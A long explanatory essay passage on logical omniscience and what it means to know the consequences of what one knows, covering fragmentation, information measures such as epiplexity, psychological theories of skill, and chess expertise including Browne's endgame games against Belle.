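Schwarz raised this objection in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* in 2004. A reader replied that a bad player doesn't look enough moves ahead. That is surely true, but Schwarz answered that fragmentation allows only one explanation of the player's mistake, which is that she failed to bring the rules and the position together. Ignorance of language doesn't explain the mistake either, since she only has to move a piece.

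These arguments succeed against Stalnaker's attempt to explain such mistakes while keeping possible worlds, but they don't show that what someone knows is independent of the task. Elga and Rayo allow that a row could instead contain finer-grained statements, which can differ even if they are true in all the same worlds. The chess table can then stay unchanged, although it doesn't explain why the player misses the move.

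### Access without fragments

In his 2026 post, Schwarz argues that the problem in such cases is "one of access, not ignorance". He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by three, the number is divisible by three exactly when a + b is. She already knew every step, and the explanation helped her put them together.

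Schwarz rejects the proposal, which Hintikka adopted in 1975, that people allow for worlds with hidden contradictions. Suppose he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He asks whether he had in mind an impossible situation in which the move was safe and, if so, whether the opponent's bishop couldn't move in that situation or could move but posed no threat. No answer seems plausible to him. A defender could reply that the model only has to show that he hadn't ruled out the move's being safe, not what he had in mind, but then the model would only record his mistake.

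He also thinks fragmentation is too crude. People can usually combine two or three facts, but not seven or eight. If the facts are in one fragment, the theory predicts that a person knows everything that follows from them. If they are in separate fragments, it doesn't explain why two are easier to combine than eight. Elga and Rayo partly answer this by also describing reasoning as a series of steps. In their example, someone offers Dr Watson a bet on a complicated sentence that is a contradiction. He attends to one part after another, and each part adds information to his table until he sees that the sentence can't be true. On this account he could stop after three steps, but the account doesn't explain why eight would be too many.

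Schwarz wants a model of how agents store information and convert it into the form they need, ideally one that doesn't depend on the details of their minds. His diagnosis is convincing, but he doesn't offer such a model, which is the hardest part of the work. He says it isn't obvious that there is one.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* concedes that we cannot ignore how the agent works. It describes a machine that receives two formulas and has a fixed time to turn one into the other by applying a rule. The machine may have time to get from the first formula to the second, and from the second to a third, but not from the first to the third. This explanation does not require the machine to have fragments. The machine has access to a fact for some purpose if it can make the relevant behaviour depend on that fact. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem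 of Mathematical Omniscience*, likewise combines Stalnaker's idea about language with a computational model of belief. A limit on computation is therefore part of the explanation again, but it now applies to a particular task.

### Is knowledge just a list of performances?

If every question gets its own row, the table may only record what the person does. We would say she knows the answer for the purpose of answering a question because she answers it, and then explain her answer by saying she knows it.

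Parikh (2007), in *Logical Omniscience in the Many Agent Case*, shows that a definition based on performance can at least exclude guessing. Ann sees the number 1,243 on a blackboard and can press a button for "prime", "composite" or "don't know". She wins a dollar if she is right, loses ten if she is wrong, and neither wins nor loses if she presses "don't know". Choosing "prime" or "composite" pays on average only if her chance of being right is more than ten in eleven. The number is composite (11 × 113), but if Ann can't tell, she should press "don't know". Parikh defines what agents know by the strategies they can follow without expecting a loss. This definition doesn't tell us what Ann would do in a different game.

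The best reply is that a good row predicts more than the performance that led us to write it. Elga and Rayo say that rows should be narrow enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically. Once someone has shown the chess player the queen move, we can use that one piece of information, together with what she wants, to predict that she will play the move, bet on it if the odds are fair, and be surprised if her opponent escapes.

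This reply works only as far as such predictions hold. If a player recognised the queen move in a diagram but not on a real board, we would need to add another row. If her answers changed with every small difference in presentation, as some language models' answers change with the wording of a question, we would again be only listing performances.

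## Whether computation without new data gives anything to learn

Suppose the beginner at the stone game fills in her table of 21 results without asking anyone or looking anything up. Defenders of closure hold that she has learned nothing, because the rules already fixed every entry. On the other three views, she may well have learned something. Both standard measures of information seem to support closure.

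### Two measures that computing barely raises

In 1948, the American mathematician Claude Shannon proposed measuring information by how surprising an outcome is. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an event with a one in eight chance carries three. The *Shannon entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is the average over its possible outcomes:

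H(X) = average of log₂(1/P(X))

If f is a fixed function, the entropy of f(X) can't exceed the entropy of X, or H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), because each value of X gives exactly one value of f(X). So f can merge outcomes but can't split them.

If someone picks a pile of one to 21 stones at random, the entropy of the pile size is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The winning move depends only on the pile size. Taking one stone wins for six of the sizes, taking two wins for five, taking three wins for another five, and the remaining five have no winning move. The entropy of the move is therefore just under two bits, less than half that of the pile size. The table as a whole has an entropy of zero, because the rules allow only one correct table.

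The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov developed a measure in the 1960s that doesn't involve probabilities. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language alters this length by no more than a constant. A function can raise it only slightly:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

To print f(x), you can run the shortest program for x and feed the result to the shortest program for f. The constant c accounts for the length of the few instructions that join the two programs.

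In the stone game, x could be the rules and the number of stones, and f could be backward induction. With 21 stones, the list of moves takes only 42 bits at two bits per move, which is too short for the bound to matter. A list covering every pile of up to a million stones takes two million bits. But a program can print it from the rules, the instructions for backward induction and the number one million, a number that takes about 20 bits. The full solution of chess also has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the labelling procedure is short.

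The result for the starting position alone has an even lower Kolmogorov complexity, because one of three tiny programs prints it. Nobody knows which of the three is correct, so low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't show that anyone has the answer.

### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers had already reached a similar conclusion through logic. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) starts from the idea that a statement's information consists of the possible worlds it rules out. The premises of a valid argument already rule out every world that the conclusion does, so on this view deduction never adds information.

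In 1945, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that Pythagoras' theorem adds nothing objectively new to the postulates of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to someone who hadn't noticed that the postulates imply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a good enough notation would let us see that one statement follows from others just by inspecting them.

Hintikka found this unsatisfactory. The British philosopher C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems about induction a scandal of philosophy, and in 1973 Hintikka added a "scandal of deduction". He wrote that any clever freshman could ask in what sense deductive reasoning gives us new information, since logic and mathematics would be pointless if it gave none.

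He answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. *Depth information* is measured by possible worlds. Deduction never increases it, and in general no program can calculate it, because no program can decide every question of logical consequence when statements can include "all" and "some". *Surface information* can always be calculated, and it can grow through deduction when a step in an argument introduces a new individual, as when someone adds a line to the figure in a geometry proof.

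The distinction between surface and depth information doesn't explain how we could learn from arguments in propositional logic, which combines whole statements using words such as "and", "or" and "not". These arguments bring in no new individuals, so their surface and depth information are the same, and by Hintikka's account we learn nothing from them. He thought this acceptable because we can check any such argument mechanically by trying every combination of true and false. D'Agostino and Floridi object that this can take far too long, and most computer scientists believe that no method is efficient for every case.

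D'Agostino and Floridi looked for the extra information in the suppositions that people make while reasoning. If you know that your keys are in the drawer or in your coat, and that they aren't in the drawer, you can conclude that they are in your coat without supposing anything. But say you know only that they are in the drawer or in your coat, that if they are in the drawer they are at home, and that if they are in your coat they are at home. To conclude that they are at home, you suppose that they are in the drawer and see what follows, then do the same for the coat. D'Agostino and Floridi call these suppositions *virtual information*, because your premises contain neither of them.

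D'Agostino and Floridi classify arguments by how deeply their suppositions are nested. Arguments at depth zero, which they call uninformative, need no suppositions, like the easy steps in a sudoku. At any fixed depth k, the number of steps a computer needs to check whether a conclusion follows grows no faster than n^(2k+2), where n is the length of the premises and the conclusion. The bound is n² at depth zero and n⁴ at depth one. With no limit on depth, the hierarchy includes all of propositional logic, and the number of steps can grow exponentially.

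The depth of an argument reflects how many suppositions we need to hold at once, but an argument can also be hard because it is long. The stone game is an example. Suppose we write out the rules pile by pile, with statements such as "if piles of one, two and three are won, a pile of four is lost". Backward induction then only combines facts that are already available, so the whole table is at depth zero, even for a million stones. This implies, oddly, that the beginner gains nothing by completing the table. If White has a forced win in chess, that conclusion is also at depth zero, although the premises would need a statement for every relevant position.

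### What AlphaZero's weights contain

AlphaZero is a modern example of the puzzle. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and the rules of chess and its training procedure are easy to describe. Yet training produced a neural network with megabytes of *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does, and with these weights it played better than any human. Where did the information in the weights come from?

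Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that neither of the standard measures, Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy, gives a sensible answer. Training involves random choices, but programs normally get these from a deterministic generator that starts from a short number called a seed. The rules, the training program and the seed then fix the final weights, so the weights have little Kolmogorov complexity, however large the file is, and their Shannon entropy can't exceed that of the seed.

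Finzi and colleagues blame both measures' assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains nothing from the finished network, because she could immediately work out its weights, or even the perfect move in any position. For anyone else, having a description of AlphaZero's training is very different from having the network that results from running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

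They propose replacement measures that depend on how much computing the observer can do. Suppose you want to send a set of data to a colleague in as few bits as possible. You first send a program that predicts the data, then whatever your colleague needs to correct its predictions. A longer program may predict better and save more bits than it costs. Now add a time limit T, and consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data set within T steps. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the total:

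|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average length of the corrections, also in bits. The length of P* is the data's *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", written S_T(X). The average length of the corrections when using P* is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure an observer can find within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is meant to capture what still looks random to her.

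A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program only has to assign every series the same probability. If the data always alternate between heads and tails, both are low. The results of the stone game also have low epiplexity, because the rule about multiples of four is short and quick to compute.

Nobody knows a program that judges chess positions well and is both short and fast. The procedure that labels each position with its result is short and makes no mistakes, but it would take far too long to run. A network such as AlphaZero's can judge a position in a fraction of a second, but it needs millions of numbers and is sometimes wrong. An observer with unlimited time would choose the short program, so she would find little structure in the results of chess positions. An observer with only a second per position would do much better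 with the network.

### More randomness but nothing to learn

A rise in time-bounded entropy alone doesn't mean that there is more to learn. A *pseudorandom generator*, for example, is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers rely on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist.

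Suppose a generator turns a seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains no more than 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to efficient programs gets a very different result. If the generator stretches k bits to n, and ε is the largest advantage that any efficient test can have, then

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

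epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. With a secure generator, nε is tiny, so the output looks like nearly a million bits of pure chance.

The proof shows that a program good at predicting the generator's output could be used to tell that output from coin tosses. To save t bits on a string of n bits, a program must give that string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the program can do this for at most 2^(n−t) strings. A series of n coin tosses is one of these strings with a probability of at most 2^−t. If the generator's output were among them noticeably more often, you could tell it from coin tosses by checking whether the program saved t bits, which no efficient test can do.

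The generator has therefore made nearly a million unpredictable bits from a 256-bit seed by computation alone. But an efficient observer without the seed can't find any patterns in the output to learn. If AlphaZero's self-play had produced only this sort of novelty, its network would have had nothing to learn.

### Estimating structure from a training run

Nobody can search through every possible program for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. As a network trains, it predicts each new piece of data, called a token, before learning from it. The *loss* is the number of bits needed to correct the prediction. It usually starts high, falls, and then levels off.

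They estimate epiplexity by measuring the area between this curve and its final level. Suppose a network's loss falls steadily from five bits per token to three over a million tokens. On average, the loss is one bit per token higher than it would have been with the final weights, so the area is a million bits, which is roughly how much the network has absorbed from the data. Coin tosses give an area of about zero because the loss never falls, and a simple pattern gives a small area because the loss falls almost at once. They estimate time-bounded entropy by multiplying the final loss by the number of tokens in the data set. If the data set also has a million tokens, the result is three million bits.

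They repeat this with different network sizes and amounts of training, and choose the combination with the smallest total among those that fit the computing budget.

The area is a rough guide, since nothing guarantees that a program of that length could reproduce the network within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues developed a stricter method, in which a "student" network learns from examples generated by a "teacher" network. At each step, they count only the bits needed to describe how the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. Together, these bits are enough to rebuild the student in a known running time. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long. The area is usually several times larger than the strict estimate, but the two mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

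### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiments use *elementary cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, that change together in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues filled rows of 64 cells at random and applied a rule 48 times to each row. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each of three rules.

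| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | 1 if either the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | switches if at least one neighbour is 1, otherwise stays the same | medium | high |

Over 48 steps, rule 15 only moves the pattern along the row, and the models soon learned to predict the result. They made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly with more computing power, because the rows contain moving patterns that collide in regular ways.

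The standard measures barely distinguish the three cases. Each rule takes eight bits to specify, the entropy of the final row is zero once you know the first row, and producing the data took the same number of steps each time. So computation can produce something to learn, depending on what is computed.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a skill that the program behind the data doesn't have. They applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells, but hid the first few cells of the starting row from the model. The model therefore had to guess the hidden cells, which the program never has to do, and it could use the parts of the final row it had already seen to rule out guesses. With h cells hidden, its loss settled at h bits, which is the best possible, but the computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This is what you would expect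 if the model had learned to test all 2^h possibilities. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h, as long as only a few cells were hidden.

### Structure that is false or useless

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but not whether that structure is correct. Suppose one network trains on the right moves for the stone game and another on the moves of a player who mistakenly thinks she should leave a multiple of ten. Both rules are short and quick to compute, so the two sets of moves have about the same epiplexity, although she will lose games she could have won. An increase in epiplexity is therefore not enough to show that anyone has gained knowledge.

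Finzi and colleagues also warn that the structure may not be useful for a particular task. They trained models on the same human chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and with enough computing power the position-first format had higher epiplexity. They then trained both models further on two new tasks. The model trained on the position-first format was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

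The theory guarantees less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the length of the data, and the proof doesn't identify any such data. For real data sets they rely on estimates, which reflect what one kind of network can find. The size of AlphaZero's weights is also a poor guide to how much structure the network has learned, because the file can be much larger than that structure.

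### What defenders of closure can still say

None of this contradicts the theorems about entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, and a defender of closure can accept all the experiments. She can also point to a further result for rule 54. When models had to predict the final row directly, their epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Beyond a certain point, a different kind of model, which worked through the intermediate rows, became the better choice. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because this model had learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly.

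The extra structure had substituted for computing time, so a learner with enough time no longer needed it. Defenders of closure would expect this. They can describe epiplexity as a measure of speed-up learning and still deny that the learner found out anything the rules did not already determine.

They can also say that working things out never provides evidence about the world. Suppose the beginner wonders whether her friend taught her the real rules. By a theorem called the *data processing inequality*, nothing she computes from his words can give her more information about this than the words themselves did. Although *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) takes the other side of the debate, it accepts a similar limit, describing deduction as informative but "non-empirical".

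But defenders of closure can't use Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure as independent evidence that the beginner had nothing to learn. Both measures ignore how much computation is needed, and the two sides disagree about whether we should ignore that. Finzi and colleagues don't settle the disagreement either, since they build a time limit into their definition.

The time limit also matters more in some cases than in others. The short program for rule 54 came within reach of an ordinary training run, but the one for chess is still far out of reach, so anyone who wants to play well has to learn structure that an observer with no time limit could do without.

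## Whether human experts recall answers or derive them quickly

People who practise a game or a kind of sum remember some of what they work out, and psychologists can test what they remember. Suppose two friends play the stone game for a month, and by the end both take one stone from 21 without hesitating. One may remember the answer for each pile, like the player with the table. The other may still divide by four, but so quickly that she no longer notices. If only explicit answers count as knowledge, only the first friend knew the move before her turn, though perhaps neither can tell whether she is remembering or calculating.

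### Storing answers or speeding up the steps

The American psychologist John Anderson developed a theory of skill called ACT, which explains how someone could get faster without memorising any answers. A learner starts with instructions that she has to recall and follow one at a time. With practice, she replaces them with if–then rules, called productions, that she can apply directly.

Carlson (1989) describes three ways this happens in ACT*, the 1980s version of the theory. *Proceduralization* builds facts about the task into the rules, so the learner no longer has to keep them in mind. *Composition* merges several steps into one. *Strengthening* makes each rule quicker to apply. A beginner at the stone game might recall that she should leave a multiple of four, then count the pile, find the next multiple down and subtract. After enough games, she might use a single rule, which is to take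 one stone when the pile is one more than a multiple of four. Since the rule isn't specific to 21 stones, she should be just as quick with 57, even if she has never seen a pile of that size.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that people get faster with practice by storing answers. Each time someone does a task, she stores a separate memory of that occasion, which Logan calls an instance. When the same problem comes up again, she starts calculating and recalling earlier occasions at the same time, and gives whichever answer arrives first. On the first trial she has no memories, so she has to calculate. Later, she has so many memories that she usually recalls an answer before she finishes calculating, even if she never gets better at calculating.

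Practice typically saves a lot of time at first and less later on, and psychologists often describe the improvement with a *power law*. An illustrative curve is

RT = 400 + 1600/√N

where RT is the response time in milliseconds on the Nth trial. The learner takes 2,000 milliseconds on the first trial, 800 on the 16th and 600 on the 64th. She saves 1,200 milliseconds between the first trial and the 16th, but only another 200 over the next 48. However much she practises, she never gets below 400, the time she needs to read the problem and respond.

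A race can produce exactly this curve. Leave aside the fixed 400 milliseconds, and suppose that the calculation and each memory take random, independent times with the same distribution. Let the chance that any one of them is still unfinished after t milliseconds be e^(−(t/a)²), where a is a constant that sets the typical time. On the Nth trial there are N runners, the calculation and N − 1 memories. The chance that all of them are unfinished after t milliseconds is

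e^(−N(t/a)²) = e^(−(t/(a/√N))²)

This is the original distribution with every time divided by √N. If the calculation alone takes 1,600 milliseconds on average, the winner takes an average of 400 milliseconds on the 16th trial. The spread of the times should shrink by the same factor, which gives researchers a second prediction to check.

We can't tell from the average curve which theory is right, because ACT* also predicts a power law, from composition and strengthening. The curve can also hide a change of method. The psychologist Timothy Rickard had people practise made-up arithmetic operations, and found that they switched completely from calculating to remembering by about the 60th time they saw each problem. Neither the average time nor the spread of times followed a power law overall, but both did within each method. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature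 of Improvement*, also argue that the law applies separately to each strategy.

Rickard's results count against Logan's idea that calculation and memory race to produce an answer. Rickard proposed that people either calculate or remember on a given trial, because they can't attend to both at once. But the results support Logan's claim that people end up storing answers, since practice helped almost exclusively on the problems they had practised.

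### Counting through the alphabet

Adults have practiced ordinary arithmetic for years, so Logan used a kind they had never done. In alphabet arithmetic, B + 4 means counting four letters on from B, through C, D and E to F. Beginners take longer when the number is larger because they have more letters to count.

Logan and Stuart Klapp gave people the same problems over many sessions until the size of the number made little difference to their speed. When they then changed the letters, larger numbers slowed people down again. People who had only become faster at counting should have stayed fast with the new letters. Giving the stone players a pile of 100 is the same kind of test. Logan and Klapp also found that people who learned a few answers by rote could stop counting after a single session.

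Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe another test, by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, which reversed the problems, so that someone who had practised D + 3 = G had to start from G and work back. People who had practised only a few problems did this quickly, as you would expect if they had stored a fact that links D, 3 and G. People who had practised many different problems, and so had less chance to memorise any of them, didn't benefit in the same way. They had apparently become better at counting forwards, which is little help in counting backwards.

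A quick answer to the reversed problem suggests that a person has stored the fact, but a slow answer doesn't show that they haven't. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack had surely stored his neighbour's name, although he couldn't recall it from her apartment number.

People therefore seem to learn in both ways, and which one a person relies on depends partly on how she practises. Repeating the same few problems encourages her to store the answers, while varying them encourages her to improve the method. Researchers have since used instance theory to explain reading, attention and typing, and *Motor control for instance* extends it to movements such as reaching.

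### What adults do with three plus four

Most children first add by counting on their fingers or under their breath. On the traditional account, they gradually memorise the sums, so an adult who sees 3 + 4 remembers that the answer is 7. The psychologists Michel Fayol, Catherine Thevenot and their colleagues argue instead that adults still count when the numbers are very small, but so fast that they mistake counting for remembering.

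Part of their evidence comes from response times. When both numbers are between one and four, adults take slightly longer to add them as the numbers get larger, leaving aside pairs such as 3 + 3. Each extra unit adds only a few hundredths of a second, which is much faster than anyone can count deliberately. They propose that people run quickly along a mental sequence of numbers, and suggest that this only works up to about four because people can't hold more items than that at the centre of attention.

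In 2012, Fayol and Thevenot reported an experiment in which adults solving arithmetic problems sometimes saw the sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. Seeing a plus or minus sign early made people faster, but seeing a multiplication sign early did not. They concluded that a plus sign triggers a general procedure that people can start before they know the numbers, whereas people recall each product as a separate fact.

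Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell reanalysed the published response times and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that some of the smallest sums didn't follow the pattern that counting predicts, and that there was no real change in the times once a number exceeded four. Campbell had earlier proposed a model in which people store the sums, but similar sums interfere with one another during recall. The model predicted the times accurately without any counting.

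*Transfer of training in simple addition* (Chen and Campbell, 2018) then tested the counting theory directly. Someone who works out 4 + 3 by counting passes through 5 and 6 on the way to 7, so she should also be practising 4 + 1 and 4 + 2. This happens in alphabet arithmetic, where practising B + 3 makes people much faster at B + 2 and B + 1. But in three experiments with a total of 108 adults, practising ordinary small sums gave no such benefit.

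People became faster at the new sums once they had repeated them, so they still had room to improve. This answers a possible defence of counting, that adults already count so well that a few more sums can't make them faster. The experiments could also detect a shared rule where people used one, since practising some sums with zero, such as 0 + 3, carried over fully to others, such as 0 + 8.

Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, replies that the case for recall is not clear-cut. Since the 1980s, he has argued that people often use rules and short cuts instead of counting or recalling a particular sum. For instance, you can add one to seven by giving the next number. The transfer experiments don't exclude this, since practising 4 + 3 wouldn't train that short cut. They make it unlikely that adults usually count to solve small sums, but some sums may still depend on a rule.

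The outcome matters to someone who counts only explicit answers as knowledge. If Chen and Campbell are right, most adults already know that three and four make seven when asked. If Fayol and Thevenot are right, adults work it out each time and mistakenly believe they remembered it. For those who also count what a person can work out quickly, adults know the sum in either case, because they have the answer in under a second.

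### What chess masters see in five seconds

People can memorise every sum of two single-digit numbers, but not the best move in every chess position. In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what strong players do instead by asking players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no clear difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players examined the consequences of bad ones.

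De Groot also showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for two to 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that the grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly, while the weakest player, a good amateur, placed about half.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then reconstructed it from memory. The positions came from published games, some from around White's 21st move and others from around the 41st. Chase and Simon also made random positions by rearranging the pieces in real ones at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt. The figures for the random positions are approximate values that Gobet and Simon (1996),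 in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, read from the original graph.

| Position | Pieces on the board | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, around move 21 | 24–26 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real, around move 41 | 12–15 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random, from around move 21 | 24–26 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master therefore didn't have an exceptional memory in general. He scored well below de Groot's grandmaster, perhaps because some of the positions came from weaker games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he couldn't make sense of those. On nine calmer positions from master games, he placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly, the club player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. He recognised the game in four of the nine, but this barely helped him, as he placed 83 per cent correctly in those four and 79 per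 cent in the other five.

Chase and Simon thought that the master saw groups of pieces, or *chunks*, where a beginner saw individual pieces. To find the boundaries between chunks, they gave the players a second task of copying a position that remained in view. Players usually placed pieces they had seen in a single glance less than two seconds apart, and paused for longer when they looked back at the board. Chase and Simon used the same two-second limit to divide the pieces players recalled from memory into chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend one another, stand side by side, or share a colour or type. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related in these ways little more often than expected by chance.

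More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three kinds: chains of pawns, the usual arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. In the positions from around move 21, his first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner's. He also recalled more chunks, nearly eight to the beginner's five. Chase and Simon hadn't expected this difference, given the hypothesis that everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks. They suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or fill some gaps by working out where pieces would usually stand.

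Later estimates put an expert's store at between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, which take about ten years to learn. Chess has 10^40 or more positions, so a master who instantly recalls a pattern usually hasn't stored an answer for the whole position. Gobet explains that chunks in this theory also serve as the "if" part of if–then rules, so that a familiar arrangement of pieces brings a move to mind. The theory combines stored patterns with compiled rules, and the master may still have to search to find out whether the move works.

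### Random positions and larger patterns

Stronger chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker ones, although textbooks reported for more than 20 years that experts lose their entire advantage on them. Gobet and Simon re-examined 13 experiments and found that the strongest players had done better than the weakest in 12 of them. Chase and Simon's own experiment was the exception. If skill made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur less than twice in a thousand. Most of the experiments did not detect the effect because it was small and they tested few people. With an extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player recalled about one more piece on random boards and about five more on real ones.

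Experts in fields other than chess also have this advantage. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments, including some with musicians and computer programmers. Experts remembered random material better in 49 of them. The average correlation between expertise and memory for this material was 0.41, or 0.29 after Sala and Gobet adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

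Small chunks explain this well. Shuffling the pieces destroys any overall plan but leaves a few familiar pairs and trios by accident, and a master who has stored more of these patterns will notice more of them. Theories that masters remember only the general character of a position have trouble explaining the result, because a random position has no general character.

Other results showed that the original theory was incomplete. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* notes that a distracting task has little effect on masters' recall and that they can recall several boards shown one after another. If masters held chunks only in short-term memory, a distracting task or a second board should make them forget the first position.

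Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, proposed that chunks which come up often grow into *templates*. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that stay in place in a common opening, and slots that a player can quickly fill with the details that vary. A master who recognises the opening only has to remember where the pieces outside the core stand. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* suggests that templates also help a player search. They let her more quickly store what she finds, look ahead from one type of position to another as well as move by move, and restore details that have faded from her mental picture of the board.

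Good recall does not prove good play, because a stored pattern helps a player only if she has also learned what to do when she sees it. *In search of templates* describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and were trained to memorise positions. Over 15 sessions, both their recall and the size of their chunks increased along power curves, though the training did not cover choosing moves.

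### Fast games and extra time

If masters mostly recognise good moves, they should still play well when they have little time to search. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* examined Garry Kasparov's results as world champion when he played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. If each of six opponents takes three minutes over a move, he has about 30 seconds for each board. He performed only slightly below his usual tournament level.

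In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than five per cent of the normal time. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall ratings. Burns concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain most of the difference between stronger and weaker players, but accepted that search also matters.

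This conclusion assumes that players have almost no time to calculate in a blitz game. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that they have some, and that stronger players calculate more accurately. A player who calculates quickly and well would then have an advantage in both blitz and slower games, so the close match between blitz results and ratings doesn't show that recognition is responsible.

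Van Harreveld and colleagues, in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), asked whether stronger players depend more on fast processes than weaker players do. If so, their advantage should survive in faster games. But in games on an internet chess server and in world championship matches, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time limits got shorter. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. However, hurried games also contain more accidents, which would make results harder to predict even if both players relied on recognition throughout.

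Chabris and Hearst avoided this problem in 2003 by counting mistakes instead of results. They used a chess program to check hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters, and found more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (2022) reports their conclusion that shorter time limits significantly reduce the quality of play. Defenders of the recognition theory replied that the results weren't clear-cut, and that their theory had always included search.

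Burns's conclusion and that of Chabris and Hearst may both be right, because Burns compared players with one another, while Chabris and Hearst compared the same players at two speeds. A grandmaster could beat a club player mainly because she recognises more, and still need time to avoid mistakes.

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, gave chess players tactical problems with a clear best move. They then used a chess program to compare the move each player favoured at first with the one she finally chose. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking, on easy problems as well as hard ones. An expert's first idea was therefore often not the best she could find, even in the kind of position she should have been good at recognising.

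Tactical problems may favour calculation, however, because a single overlooked reply can ruin a promising move. Raab (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave players both tactical positions and strategic ones, which turn on long-term plans. Less skilled players had more trouble with the tactical positions, especially when they had to choose quickly. A recent replication by Raab and colleagues, with slightly weaker players, again found that both skill and the type of position mattered. But unlike in the original, the first move that came to mind was not clearly better than later ones among the lower-rated players. A player's ability to rely on recognition seems to depend on how much she has stored and on the type of position.

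### Walter Browne and the queen against the rook

Strong players used to regard king and queen against king and rook as an easy win for the side with the queen. Then Ken Thompson built a tablebase for this ending and had his chess machine Belle defend with the rook. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players at a tournament, including the grandmaster and US champion Walter Browne, calling the task "quite easy" and then failing at it repeatedly.

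ChessBase places these attempts in the early 1980s, but other accounts date Browne's two games against Belle to 1978. He had to win within 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle* reports that the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded that he couldn't win in time. He studied the ending and asked for a rematch. *Mark Rubery Chess* reports that Browne won the rook on the 50th move, the last one available. Over the final 16 moves, he repeatedly reached positions in which Belle would have been safe if it could have passed, but every legal move worsened its position.

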